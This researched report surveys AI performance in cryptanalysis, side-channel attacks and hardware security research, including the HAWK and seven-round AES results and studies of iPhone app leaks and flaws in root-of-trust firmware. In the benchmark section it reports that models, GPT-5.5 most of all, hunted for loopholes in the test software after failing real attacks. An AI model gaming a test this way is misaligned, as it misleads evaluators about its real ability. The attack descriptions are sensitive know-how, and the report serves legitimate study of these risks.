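Older Claude models did much worse. Haiku 4.5, a small model from autumn 2025, broke none of the 49 schemes, and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine. Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, broke 34. Neither 2025 model was the strongest available at the time, so their results probably understate what AI could do then. But Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 belong to the same product line, so the jump between them is good evidence of fast progress.

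Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right attack but couldn't turn it into working code. The newer models had a milder version of this problem. Typically, a model found the weakness, passed the mathematics to a general-purpose solver, and ran out of time before it finished. Some also chose a harder goal than necessary, such as recovering the whole key when a simple forgery would have won the game.

Mythos 5 did much better with more time. Given 16 hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes. The additional schemes it broke included SIKE, which had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition before researchers found a practical attack. Mythos 5 took about nine hours to carry out that attack. In Tier 2, the longer limit let it solve 57 tasks that it had failed to solve in two hours. In about 49 of those, it had already found the weakness during the two-hour run.

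### Recall or rediscovery

Contamination is a risk in Tier 1 because the attacks are public and may be in the models' training data. Fluri and colleagues read the records of the successful attempts to see where each attack had come from. Often a model had used a variant of the published attack or a different route, which suggests that it had worked out at least part of the attack itself. In other cases the model was clearly recalling a known attack. For example, the Claude models named the standard attack on FEAL-4, an old cipher, before they had read much of its code.

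The records don't always show whether a model remembered an attack or derived it, because the rules may have affected what the models wrote. The researchers had forbidden agents to look up attacks. While working on a scheme called TRIAD, Mythos 5 noted that attacks on the scheme existed but that it "must work from first principles". A model following such an instruction could present a remembered attack as a new derivation. Remembering an attack also isn't always enough. The researchers gave agents the published paper for some schemes, and this helped only unevenly. On a scheme called pqsigrm, the paper led a model towards an attack that needed a lot of computation, and the model missed a forgery needing much less, which it had found without the paper.

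A better test used AIMer, a signature scheme from a Korean competition. An efficient attack on it was published in May 2026, after every tested model's stated training cutoff. The attack applies when someone uses the same secret with many different public numbers. Each number gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so more numbers make the attack easier. The paper describes a simple method that needs about 109 numbers and a much more sophisticated one that can work with as few as 11.

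Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recovered the secret when they could use about 256 numbers. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 recovered it with 150 and with 25. They used a shortcut that isn't in the paper and needs only about 24 numbers. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the paper's sophisticated method.

The models could therefore develop a good elementary attack without having seen one, but their attacks were much worse than the best human work on the same problem. The results are only suggestive, because they come from one scheme and are inconsistent. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both failed at the easiest setting, with 256 numbers, although the method they used with 25 numbers would also have worked there.

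### New flaws in complete schemes

Language models started far behind other kinds of AI in cryptanalysis. Since 2019, researchers have trained specialised neural networks to help analyse weakened ciphers, but several tests of language models in 2024 and 2025 used toy ciphers such as Vigenère, which people broke in the 19th century. According to Anthropic, models in mid-2025 couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

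In CryptanalysisBench, the five models together broke 14 of the Tier 2 schemes at full strength. Ten breaks relied on bugs in the sample code. Two more, of LIMA and DAGS, relied on gaps in the written specification, so a program could follow the specification faithfully and still be insecure. The last two, of SpoC and KINDI, relied on design flaws that Fluri and colleagues believe nobody had reported before.

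SpoC encrypts messages and protects them from alteration. It mixes the key into an internal state and scrambles that state as it processes the message. Anyone can reverse the scrambling, so the scheme is safe only if outsiders never see the whole state. But one version of SpoC leaves out the first scrambling step when there is nothing to process. An attacker can work out the full state by comparing the output for an empty message with the output for a very short one, then reverse the scrambling and read the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently. Earlier published attacks had worked only on weakened versions or needed a lot of data.

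KINDI lets two parties agree on a secret key. In many such schemes, the recipient detects tampering by decrypting the incoming message, encrypting the result again and checking that it matches what arrived. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and justified the omission with a proof that only one encrypted message could decrypt to any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. Slightly altered messages sometimes decrypt to the same key, and an attacker who observes which alterations change the key can gradually recover the recipient's secret.

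Neither scheme won its competition, and experts had probably studied both less than they had studied the winners. The models made no progress on most of the full-strength schemes. They often concluded correctly that a scheme was secure, then spent the remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 searched for loopholes most aggressively, while Opus 4.8 more often tried a real attack and then reported that it had failed.

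The results on weakened versions need more caution because some of those versions contained accidental flaws. Cryptographers have standard ways to weaken well-known ciphers, but not most of these schemes, so the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to suggest smaller parameters. One weakened version of Twister never read the last part of the message, so any two messages that differed only there had the same hash. Each model succeeded at eight or nine tasks because of such flaws.

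Fluri and colleagues separated these wins from genuine cryptanalysis, which Mythos 5 used to break 38 of the easiest weakened versions and the other models used to break 13 to 21. Mythos 5 broke about eight of the hardest versions, and the others broke about one each. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Mythos 5, but anyone can check the attacks by running the programs.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

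HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Its designers intended it to resist attacks by quantum computers, which could one day break most signature schemes in use today. In May 2026, NIST named HAWK one of nine candidates in the third round of its competition for new signature schemes.

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are endlessly repeating grids of points. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote for cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, compares a lattice to the corners of the tiles on a floor, but in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key describes the grid with short, tidy directions, while the public key describes the same grid with long, scrambled ones. Scrambling a description is easy, but recovering a tidy one seems to be extremely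 hard.

The difficulty depends mainly on the size of the hardest subproblem the attacker has to solve. If that subproblem has $\beta$ dimensions, a common estimate of the work is

$$2^{0.292\,\beta}$$

Halving $\beta$ therefore halves the exponent, which cuts the work by far more than half. In HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target for attackers, the new attack has to solve a subproblem in 129 dimensions, compared with 211 for the best earlier attack.

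The saving comes from a symmetry, like that of a square-tiled floor, which looks the same after a quarter turn because every corner lands where a corner was. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew an unusual symmetry of HAWK's grid could roughly halve the scheme's bits of security (the exponent in the work estimate), but nobody had found a useful one.

Mythos Preview found a way to get one from the public key. HAWK's arithmetic uses a special kind of number, and its rules still work if you reverse the sign of the basic building block. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, call this reversal $\tau$. If $B$ is the secret key, the attack looks for

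$$V = B^{-1}\tau(B)$$

which describes how the secret key differs from its reversed version. An attacker can't calculate $V$ directly without knowing $B$. But the attack uses the public key to build a new grid with half as many dimensions, in which $V$ is one of the shortest steps from one point to another. Known methods can find the shortest steps. The attacker then works back from $V$ to a key that signs messages just as well as the original. Earlier attacks on related problems had used a different symmetry, which would have produced a larger grid and a slower attack.

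According to Anthropic, the estimated work to attack HAWK-256 falls from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Straznickas and Weis put the earlier figure at $2^{62}$, which would make the new attack about 17 million times faster than the old one. The attack is now practical, with an expected time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, as reported by The Hacker News, a security news site. If running time followed Anthropic's estimates exactly, the earlier attack would have taken the same server about 28,000 years.

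HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are the versions intended for real use. The table gives the formula's estimate and a more detailed count of the basic computing operations in the whole attack.

| Version | Formula, before | Formula, after | Detailed count, before | Detailed count, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{62}$ | $2^{38}$ | – | – |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{132}$ | $2^{75}$ | $2^{150}$ | at most $2^{108}$ |
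| HAWK-1024 | $2^{274}$ | $2^{150}$ | $2^{288}$ | at most $2^{182}$ |

According to the formula, HAWK-512 is still $2^{37}$ times harder to break than HAWK-256, so the same server would need tens of millions of years. The attack also doesn't work against Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. Several AI agents worked together, with access to published research and mathematical software. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another developed it, and they eventually agreed that it worked. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic describes the operator's guidance as project management, such as advice on how to track ideas and which software to use for checking results.

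Straznickas and Weis describe most of the mathematical discoveries as "AI-assisted" and say they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. They say it is harder to credit earlier researchers properly when an AI has done much of the work, and they thank the HAWK team for helping them do so.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result on NIST's public mailing list within about five hours, and that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal, which The Hacker News dates to 29 July. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the team said the change would make it uncompetitive.

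Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the result is very meaningful because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard. He also notes that the result required no fundamentally new mathematics. The model combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which Green thinks is the kind of work AI does especially well.

### Seven rounds of AES

The AES-128 cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and each additional round makes an attack much harder. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list take about $2^{16}$ operations against five rounds, $2^{40}$ against six and roughly $2^{100}$ against seven. Cryptographers study these shorter versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

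Mythos Preview improved a 2013 "meet-in-the-middle" attack on the seven-round version. In this kind of attack, the attacker calculates forward from the original message and backward from the encrypted one, then looks for a match. To save time, the attacker does part of the calculation in advance and stores the results in a very large table. In the 2013 attack, the attacker had to guess one unknown value, which had 256 possibilities, and search the table again for each guess.

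The model found a way to label the table's entries so that the label is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct. This method, which Anthropic calls the Möbius Bridge, makes the guess unnecessary, but the labels take longer to calculate. With several other improvements the model found, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how the researchers measure running time.

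The attack is still impractical. The attacker has to persuade the victim to encrypt about $2^{105}$ chosen messages with the same secret key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. The attacker's own calculations are far fewer, at $2^{89}$ operations by Green's estimate. Another, older attack on seven rounds needs about $2^{99}$ operations but only $2^{97}$ encrypted messages, so it takes less work overall if the victim's encryptions are counted.

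Nobody can run the full attack to measure its speed. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic ran the whole attack only on a miniature AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, it timed the parts separately and calculated the total. Green doubts that the improvement would be as large in practice. He calls the attack a modest advance on earlier work and finds it much less interesting than the HAWK attack, though he thinks the technique is worth studying.

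Humans contributed little to the mathematics. A researcher chose seven-round AES as the target and built a harness in which the model could propose and test ideas. The model at first assessed the task as impossible, and the researcher's later messages mostly urged it to look for something new and worth publishing. The model produced the key idea three days after the last of these messages. Developing the attack took about a billion tokens of model output and again cost roughly $100,000.

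Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an outside account, adds that the model didn't decide by itself to study AES or to publish. It treats the researchers as responsible for the work and the model as their tool.

### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic briefly describes two further results on weakened ciphers. One is on LEA, an international standard for small devices with little computing power. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ operations. Mythos Preview developed an attack that needs fewer than $2^{30}$ (about a billion) encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

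This is a much larger improvement than the one on AES, because it turns an impossible attack into one that anyone with the code could run. The researchers can also test the attack by checking whether it recovers a randomly chosen key. In July they were still working out how much data it needs and why some keys are harder to recover than others. The attack doesn't extend to the full cipher, which has 11 more rounds.

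Mythos Preview found a practical way to recover the key from a six-round version of Serpent, the cipher that came second to the eventual AES in NIST's competition. Published attacks on that version needed more than $2^{70}$ pairs of messages and $2^{90}$ decryptions. The new attack does not threaten the full cipher, which has 32 rounds. The model also made small improvements, of less than a factor of ten, to attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and on two hash functions, Poseidon and SHA-1.

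Anthropic chose which of these results to publish, so they don't show how often the model fails when it attacks a new cipher. CryptanalysisBench is a better guide to the failure rate, and even the strongest model usually failed on full-strength schemes.

### Neat mathematics and messy ciphers

Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes such as HAWK than against symmetric ciphers such as AES, where both sides share one secret key. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction but hard to reverse without the key owner's secret. Cryptographers know only a handful of suitable problems, and all have a neat structure. Green thinks too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks, especially on the newer problems meant to resist quantum computers.

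A symmetric cipher doesn't need that structure. It only has to be fast and scramble the data thoroughly, so designers deliberately make it messy. Green doubts that more hours of AI work will be enough to break such a cipher without an entirely new technique.

The difference between the HAWK and AES results fits this view, but earlier scrutiny could explain it equally well, because AES is one of the most heavily studied ciphers in the world and HAWK was only a few years old. LEA and SpoC are symmetric, like AES, but have had much less attention. Mythos Preview made a practical attack on just over half of LEA's rounds, and two models completely broke one version of SpoC. However, SpoC's flaw was in how the scheme used its scrambling step, and the models found no weakness in the step itself.

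Green also thinks AI has become good at cryptanalysis at a convenient time. Organisations are still moving from today's public-key schemes to new ones that should resist quantum computers. If a candidate such as HAWK has a weakness, its designers can withdraw it before anyone depends on it.

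## Side channels

Even a sound cipher in a bug-free program can leak its key through a side channel, such as the time the computation takes. In 2026, researchers used AI agents to rebuild well-known side-channel attacks and to find new leaks in a phone's operating system. There is much less evidence that AI can steal secrets from a real victim this way.

### How a correct program leaks

A program that compares a typed password with the right one letter by letter and stops at the first difference is like the door keypad that beeps at the first wrong digit. It works correctly, accepting only the right password, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct letters at the start.

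If the password has eight lower-case letters, there are $26^8$ possibilities, or about 209 billion. An attacker who can time the replies tries each letter in the first position, keeps the one that gets the slowest reply, and repeats this for each remaining position. That takes at most $26 \times 8 = 208$ guesses.

The attacker's main problem is noise. Comparing one letter takes a tiny fraction of a second, and other activity on the machine or the network changes the reply time by far more. The attacker therefore repeats each guess and averages the results. If single measurements vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ of them varies by only

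$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the noise is 100 times larger than the timing difference the attacker is looking for, the attacker must average 10,000 measurements of each guess just to reduce the noise to the size of that difference. The usual fix is to compare every letter before answering, so that all wrong guesses take the same time.

### What the attacker has to share or attach

In a cache-timing attack, the attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the victim, for example as another customer of a cloud service. Programs on the same processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, so each can push the other's data out. In a technique called Prime+Probe, which dates from the mid-2000s, the attacker fills part of the cache, lets the victim run, and measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim has used that part of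 the cache. If the victim's key determines which parts it uses, the attacker can gradually work out the key.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early to save time. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded can stay in the cache. A Spectre attacker trains the processor to predict one outcome, then causes a wrong prediction that makes the victim's program briefly read a secret. The attacker usually recovers the secret by timing the cache. The attacker must share the processor's prediction hardware as well as the cache, and the victim's program must contain a suitable piece of code. But the attack can expose data that the program would never have read in normal use.

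Power and electromagnetic attacks don't require the attacker to share hardware with the victim. A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is processing. The attacker can measure this variation by attaching an instrument to the power supply or holding an antenna close to the chip, or in software if it can read the processor's own power meter. The AI studies discussed below all took their measurements in software.

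### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Reproducing a known attack on a new processor mainly means adapting existing code. Working examples of the famous attacks are public, but each was written for one processor and usually fails on another because their caches and clocks differ.

Finding a new leak means discovering that something an attacker can measure depends on someone else's activity in a way nobody has reported. The researcher can do this on their own device, with nothing else running, and repeat the experiment as often as they like.

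Reproducing Spectre on a laboratory machine doesn't show that an AI system can extract a secret from a real victim, which is usually harder. The attacker didn't write the victim's software, may not know when it uses the secret, and has to pick out the signal while other programs run. Nobody confirms which recovered bytes are right.

### Rebuilding known attacks

*uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann et al., 2026) tested the reproduction task in May 2026 on three models that were already old: GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and Qwen3-Coder (July 2025). The researchers supplied the vulnerable function and chose the secret. A Spectre attempt counted as a success if the agent's program recovered at least half of the secret's bytes.

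To find out which kinds of help mattered, they ran Qwen3-Coder ten times in each of four set-ups, all on the same ARM processor.

| Set-up | Successful runs out of ten |
|---|---|
| One agent with specialised measuring tools | 0 |
| One agent with the tools and reference documents | 5 |
| Two agents with the documents but without the tools | 1 |
| Two agents with the tools and the documents | 7 |

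The agent working without documents repeatedly left out necessary steps or put them in the wrong place. In a similar attempt by GPT-4o, the processor finished its safety check before it could guess wrongly, so nothing leaked. The program still compiled and ran normally, and its source code had no obvious errors.

The other problem was that when no secret appeared, the agent often attributed its own mistakes to background noise or the processor's protections and stopped early. This is an easy mistake in side-channel work because noise and protections do hide leaks. In the two-agent set-ups, one agent wrote the program and the other checked it. The second agent needed hardware measurements to tell a coding error from a badly adjusted program, which probably explains why two agents without the tools did so poorly.

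The table is good evidence that the full set-up beats an unaided agent, but not that the second agent helped. With only ten runs each, the 95% intervals for the success rate overlap widely, at 24–76% for five successes and 40–89% for seven.

The reference documents also make the task easier. Each one explains why a particular step matters, how to write it and where to put it. The models drafted the documents by comparing their failed attempts with a working attack, and a human expert corrected some of the drafts. GPT-4o needed eight documents for Spectre, including five that an expert corrected, while Claude Sonnet 4 needed five and no corrections. Documents written for one model worked much less well for another.

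With this help, the models reproduced Spectre in 60–100% of runs on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. Each attempt on the AMD machine took an average of roughly four to seven minutes and cost about $1 to $3. When Dipta and colleagues replaced the vulnerable function with five other versions that required changes to the attack, the success rate was between 40% and 80%.

The models also succeeded at Prime+Probe in 70–80% of runs, but that task only required the program to show a timing difference when the victim was active, not to recover a secret. Without the documents, no model built a working Prime+Probe attack, and only GPT-4o succeeded at Spectre, in two of ten runs on the AMD processor.

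These low unaided scores don't reliably predict how newer models will perform. Claude Sonnet's score in the cryptanalysis tests rose almost fourfold within months, and a similar jump is possible in the side-channel tests. The researchers say they found no new vulnerabilities, and they expect attackers to need much more work to turn the programs into real exploits.

### Mapping an unfamiliar processor

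Adapting an attack to a new processor is easier if the attacker knows how that processor makes its guesses, which manufacturers often don't publish. In *ProcReverser*, a study from November, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work this out by experiment.

The study used two chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard. In 2018 the organisation behind RISC-V said that none of the RISC-V chips announced by then was vulnerable to Spectre. Other researchers have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on commercial RISC-V chips, including both chips in this study. A defence that works on one chip may not work on another, so defences have to be tested on each chip.

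Lyu and colleagues wrote 26 questions about a processor's behaviour, such as whether one program's activity affects the guesses the processor makes for another. Five agents, all running the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, divided the work. One designed an experiment, another reviewed the plan, and the others wrote the test program, diagnosed its failures and interpreted the measurements. Ordinary code then checked the data against predictions that the agents had registered in advance. If the data couldn't distinguish between two explanations, the agents had to run another test.

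The researchers knew the right answers to 16 of the questions for a commercial chip, the XuanTie C910, and to 20 for a simulated processor. The table gives the share of single attempts that produced the right answer.

| Set-up | C910 | Simulated processor |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| One agent with the evidence check | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Five agents | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| Five agents with the evidence check | 81.3% | 83.0% |

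In five attempts, the full system correctly answered 15 of the 16 C910 questions and all 20 simulator questions at least once. It used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent.

The evidence check helped the agents determine, for example, whether the simulated processor was fetching data before programs requested it. Reading data in order was more than twice as fast as reading it in random order, and without the check the agents concluded that the processor was fetching data early, when that feature was switched off. As in uGen, an agent had settled on a convenient explanation for an ambiguous measurement. With the check on, the system detected that the agents had never made the comparison that would settle the question, and they ran it and got the right answer.

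Much of the C910's design is public, so GLM-5.3-Flash may have seen some of the answers in training. The simulator is a better test because the researchers could change hidden settings. For example, they doubled the size of the small memory that the processor uses to predict where a program resumes after a subroutine. The agents identified both sizes correctly.

On another commercial chip, the SiFive P550, the system reported findings for 23 of the 26 questions and left three undecided. The researchers had no independent set of answers to compare the findings with, so this count doesn't measure accuracy. Some findings covered only part of the question.

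*ProcReverser* maps the conditions that Spectre-type attacks depend on, but it doesn't extract secrets. On the C910, it failed in all five attempts to measure how far the processor runs ahead after a wrong prediction. That distance limits how much an attacker can do before the processor corrects itself.

### New leaks on the iPhone

In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (May 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues looked for unreported leaks that an ordinary iPhone app running in the background could use to work out what the user is doing in other apps. The app can't read other apps' data, but it can get the amount of free storage from the operating system, or time a small task on the graphics chip, which takes longer when another app is using the chip.

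Gemini 3 Pro read the system's documentation and proposed 80 such measurements. Automated checks, partly run by the same model, then tested whether each one existed, whether an ordinary app could take it, and whether it revealed anything useful. The checks rejected 41 proposals, 30 because they revealed too little, 10 because they were impossible for an ordinary background app, and one because it was a duplicate. No earlier study had reported the other 39 as a way for an iPhone app to spy on others, though the physical effects behind them, such as programs competing for a chip, were already known. Proposing and checking all 80 cost less than $2 in model fees.

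The researchers then recorded these measurements while opening apps and websites on their own phones, and trained a separate statistical model to recognise the patterns. With the best mix of old and new measurements, the model identified which of 100 apps was open 98.1% of the time and which of 100 websites 96.7% of the time. With only new measurements, its accuracy was 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. It identified the app 93.1% of the time from free storage alone.

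The leaks could expose personal information. In Flo, a health app, the method distinguished between six actions, such as turning on pregnancy tracking and logging a period, with 97% accuracy. Xu and colleagues also got a monitoring app, presented as an audio player, through Apple's App Store review, but never released it. They reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when they wrote the paper.

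Most of the tests used older versions of iOS, but the attack also worked on the much more recent iOS 26.4.2. Accuracy on that version was 96.5% for websites and 82.0% for apps, with only four training examples per app. Adding enough random noise to the readings cut website accuracy to about 30%, but the noise would also make them less useful to legitimate apps.

This is evidence that a language model can help find new leaks, but it covers a fairly favourable case. The measurements go through documented software functions, so the model could find candidates by reading, and a quick test could reject the bad ones. GPT-4o found 34 usable measurements, so the search didn't depend on the newest model. The study excludes power and electromagnetic measurement, as well as attacks that require direct access to the processor's internal state.

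### No credited processor flaw so far

By the end of November 2026, there appeared to be no public report crediting a frontier model with discovering a new processor flaw comparable to Spectre. Some announcements could be mistaken for one. In May, for example, the security company Calif used Mythos Preview to help develop an attack on Apple computers with the M5 chip. *Apple's macOS Security Reportedly Cracked With Help From Claude Mythos* (Kamel, 2026) reports that the model helped find vulnerabilities in the macOS operating system, not in the chip.

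Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw the company found with an internal research model. Firmware is the software that starts a machine, so this flaw is closer to the hardware, but again it was not in the processor itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026) also lists only software flaws.

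The lack of a public report is weak evidence that AI can't find such flaws. AI companies have mostly used their models to look for flaws in software. Researchers also tend to keep processor flaws secret while manufacturers prepare fixes, so a discovery could stay unannounced for months. Conventional tools that test large numbers of instruction sequences have been finding timing leaks in processors for years, and an AI agent could presumably run and improve these tools.

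### Noise and unfair comparisons

None of these studies attacked a victim outside the researchers' control. uGen ran on machines prepared just for its tests. The iPhone study used real phones and popular apps, but the researchers triggered every event themselves, and the statistical model only had to choose among 100 known apps or websites. A real user may visit thousands of other sites, and even a small rate of false matches among those would make the results much less reliable.

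Human researchers often skip realistic tests too, which makes it hard to say how far behind AI is. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, a September review by Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), examined 83 papers on hardware side channels published at leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. It looked for 19 kinds of flaw in how the papers tested their attacks and found an average of 5.72 per paper, counting partial ones. Of the 81 papers where a noise test was relevant, 30 had none and another 21 had an incomplete one. Many papers also tested their attacks on old encryption code whose weaknesses developers had fixed long ago.

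Unfair comparisons were the most common serious flaw, affecting 35 of the 52 papers to which the question applied. Typically, a paper compared its figures with those of an earlier study that had used a different machine or noise level. Definitions of "error rate" also varied, with some papers counting only wrong bits and others also counting missing or added bits. Fayolle and colleagues left out papers purely about Spectre-type attacks, so their figures don't apply directly to uGen or *ProcReverser*. But side-channel results on any processor can change a great deal with small changes in the set-up.

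The success rates in the three AI studies can't be ranked against one another either. The 70% in uGen is the share of programs that recovered at least half of a planted secret, the 81% in *ProcReverser* is the accuracy of answers about a chip's design, and the 98% in the iPhone study is the accuracy of picking the right app from a list.

A fair comparison can also change what a result seems to show. The iPhone study scored 98.1% at identifying apps, against 94.1% for the best earlier study, but it also used a better statistical model. When Xu and colleagues gave that model the earlier study's measurements, it scored 97.8%, so the AI-assisted selection of measurements accounted for very little of the gain. For websites, the selection accounted for nearly all of the gain, with 96.7% against 93.6%. The new measurements on their own did slightly worse than the old ones at both tasks, so they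 are most useful to an attacker after Apple has blocked the old ones.

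## Hardware and physical access

An AI agent can look for leaks from inside a phone app, but it can't take the cover off a smart lock. Much of hardware hacking, however, involves no physical work. An attacker who wants the keys stored in a smart lock may have to get hold of the lock, read its firmware or chip design to find a mistake, and attach instruments to the chip to measure or disturb it.

Reading firmware and chip designs is close to ordinary software analysis, because both are written as code. Bench work needs equipment, and every attempt takes time on a real device. To get physical access to the lock, an AI needs a body or a person willing to help. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI could read firmware and chip designs, but much less evidence that it could do bench work or get physical access.

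### Reading firmware and chip designs

Many devices contain a root of trust, a chip or part of a chip that checks the rest of the system's software before letting it run. If the root of trust has a flaw, an attacker may be able to load altered software or steal secret keys. Manufacturers build some of the root of trust's code permanently into the chip, so a flaw in that code stays in every device sold.

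In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for such flaws in three open-source projects. Caliptra is a root of trust for data-centre chips, OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks, and OpenPRoT checks the firmware of a server's other components. One agent summarised each project, and others each read a single file and listed possible flaws. A reviewing agent tried to reject each finding. If a finding survived, another agent wrote a test to demonstrate it in the project's own simulation software.

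The agents also received a short description of what the chip must protect and from whom, which they needed because secure chips contain code that looks like a mistake. Programs usually store "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1, which differ by one bit, so a fault that flips that bit can turn a refusal into an approval. OpenTitan instead uses two longer numbers that differ in eight bits, and it immediately repeats some checks. An agent that doesn't know why the code does this may report a repeated check as an error, or miss a place where the repetition is absent. In tests on Caliptra's runtime firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash, experts accepted all of the full system's findings, but only 76% when the agents worked without the description.

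Many of the flaws had little to do with electronics. For example, Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to give them, much like the website that showed a neighbour's electricity bill. Of 34 known flaws in Caliptra's core firmware, 15 were race conditions or failures to check permission, identity or a signature.

Maintainers confirmed 64 of the system's findings as previously unknown security flaws. Thirty-seven came from nine scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware, three with each of three models, and the other 27 came from one scan each of five other targets. MacDonald and colleagues didn't remove repeats between the Caliptra scans, so the number of different flaws is lower. For example, the 24 findings from the scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash amount to about 16 separate issues.

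| Target | Findings left after review | Confirmed by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra: start-up code and message handling of its control unit | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra: software that gives other components an identity | 0 | – |
| OpenTitan: boot firmware | 3 | 3 |
| OpenTitan: top level of the chip design | 5 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT: platform services | 11 | 10 |

The five findings in OpenTitan's chip design are the most direct evidence on hardware, because they concern the circuits rather than the firmware that runs on them. The agents found them with the same method, plus some guidance on the design language.

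However, a confirmed finding isn't a demonstrated attack. The researchers' definition includes missing protections that would matter only if someone could also attack the chip physically. Experts also disagreed about how to judge findings. At least two Caliptra maintainers labelled each of 56 findings, some of them from simpler systems used for comparison, and agreed only about half the time, which is no better than chance. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself and rejected 32 of the 56, while the main reviewer rejected 15. The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves and accepted 20 of those findings.

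They also used the 34 known flaws to measure how many the system misses. Developers had fixed all of these after the tested models' stated training cutoffs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system found 10 and the best single agent found 7. With Gemini 4 Argon, the system found 17 and the best single agent found 12. With either model, the system reported none of the seven flaws that called for extra hardening, such as wiping secrets from memory after use. The agents that read the files noticed a few of these, but the reviewing agent dismissed them. With Argon, it did so because the firmware gave an attacker no direct way to read the memory in question. That may be sound for a remote attacker, but someone with instruments might have another way to read it.

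All the tests ran on ordinary computers, using simulated hardware or software stand-ins for hardware. Maintainers rejected one finding because it relied on a stand-in, and the real chip's circuits would have blocked the access. The system can never confirm that a missing protection against fault injection matters, because that would require injecting a fault into a real chip.

An attacker also needs access to the code. These three projects publish theirs, but the maker of a smart lock may not. The attacker would then have to extract the firmware from the device, which can require hands-on work with the hardware.

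### Hardware hacking competitions

Some contests with "hardware" in their name also involve only reading. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, describe the methods they used at Hack@DAC in 2024 and 2025 and at Hack@CHES in 2025. Players receive the design files of a chip, in this case a version of OpenTitan with deliberately inserted flaws, and never handle a physical chip.

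The researchers used GPT-4o alongside conventional tools that simulate the design, scan it for suspicious code, feed it unusual inputs, or prove mathematically that it obeys a rule. They divided the design into parts and concentrated on those that handled secrets or controlled access. They gave GPT-4o the relevant code, the secrets to protect and the rules for who could reach them. It then suggested possible flaws and wrote rules that a checking tool could test. The researchers accepted its suggestions only after a simulation or a formal check supported them.

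The team gives three examples of flaws that GPT-4o helped identify. One disabled a protection against power measurement in the chip's encryption unit, another caused the chip to wipe secret data under the wrong condition, and the third let software read a secret key. Conventional tools also found the last two, so those examples don't show that the model added much. GPT-4o later helped adapt existing tests or write new ones to reproduce flaws the team had already reported.

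Paria and colleagues don't say how many flaws they confirmed in total or measure how much of the work people did. People seem to have done a great deal, since they prepared the model's material and checked its output. In MacDonald and colleagues' system, people wrote a description of each chip's security needs and judged the final findings, but agents did most of the work in between. This looks like a large change from the competition method. However, the newer system had better models and a better harness, and it searched for real flaws while the contests used planted ones, so the two accounts don't show which change mattered most.

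### What models know about physical attacks

An attacker working on a physical device also has to understand why an experiment failed. *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what 11 models knew about protecting small connected devices from an attacker with physical access. Its 380 questions cover side channels, fault injection, defences, certification and related subjects. The models answered without tools or devices.

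| Type of question | Best model | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 98.6% | 93.3% |
| Writing code | 95.1% | 74.5% |
| Diagnosing a described problem | 88.4% | 70.6% |
| Judging a claim and giving reasons | 58.8% | 47.2% |

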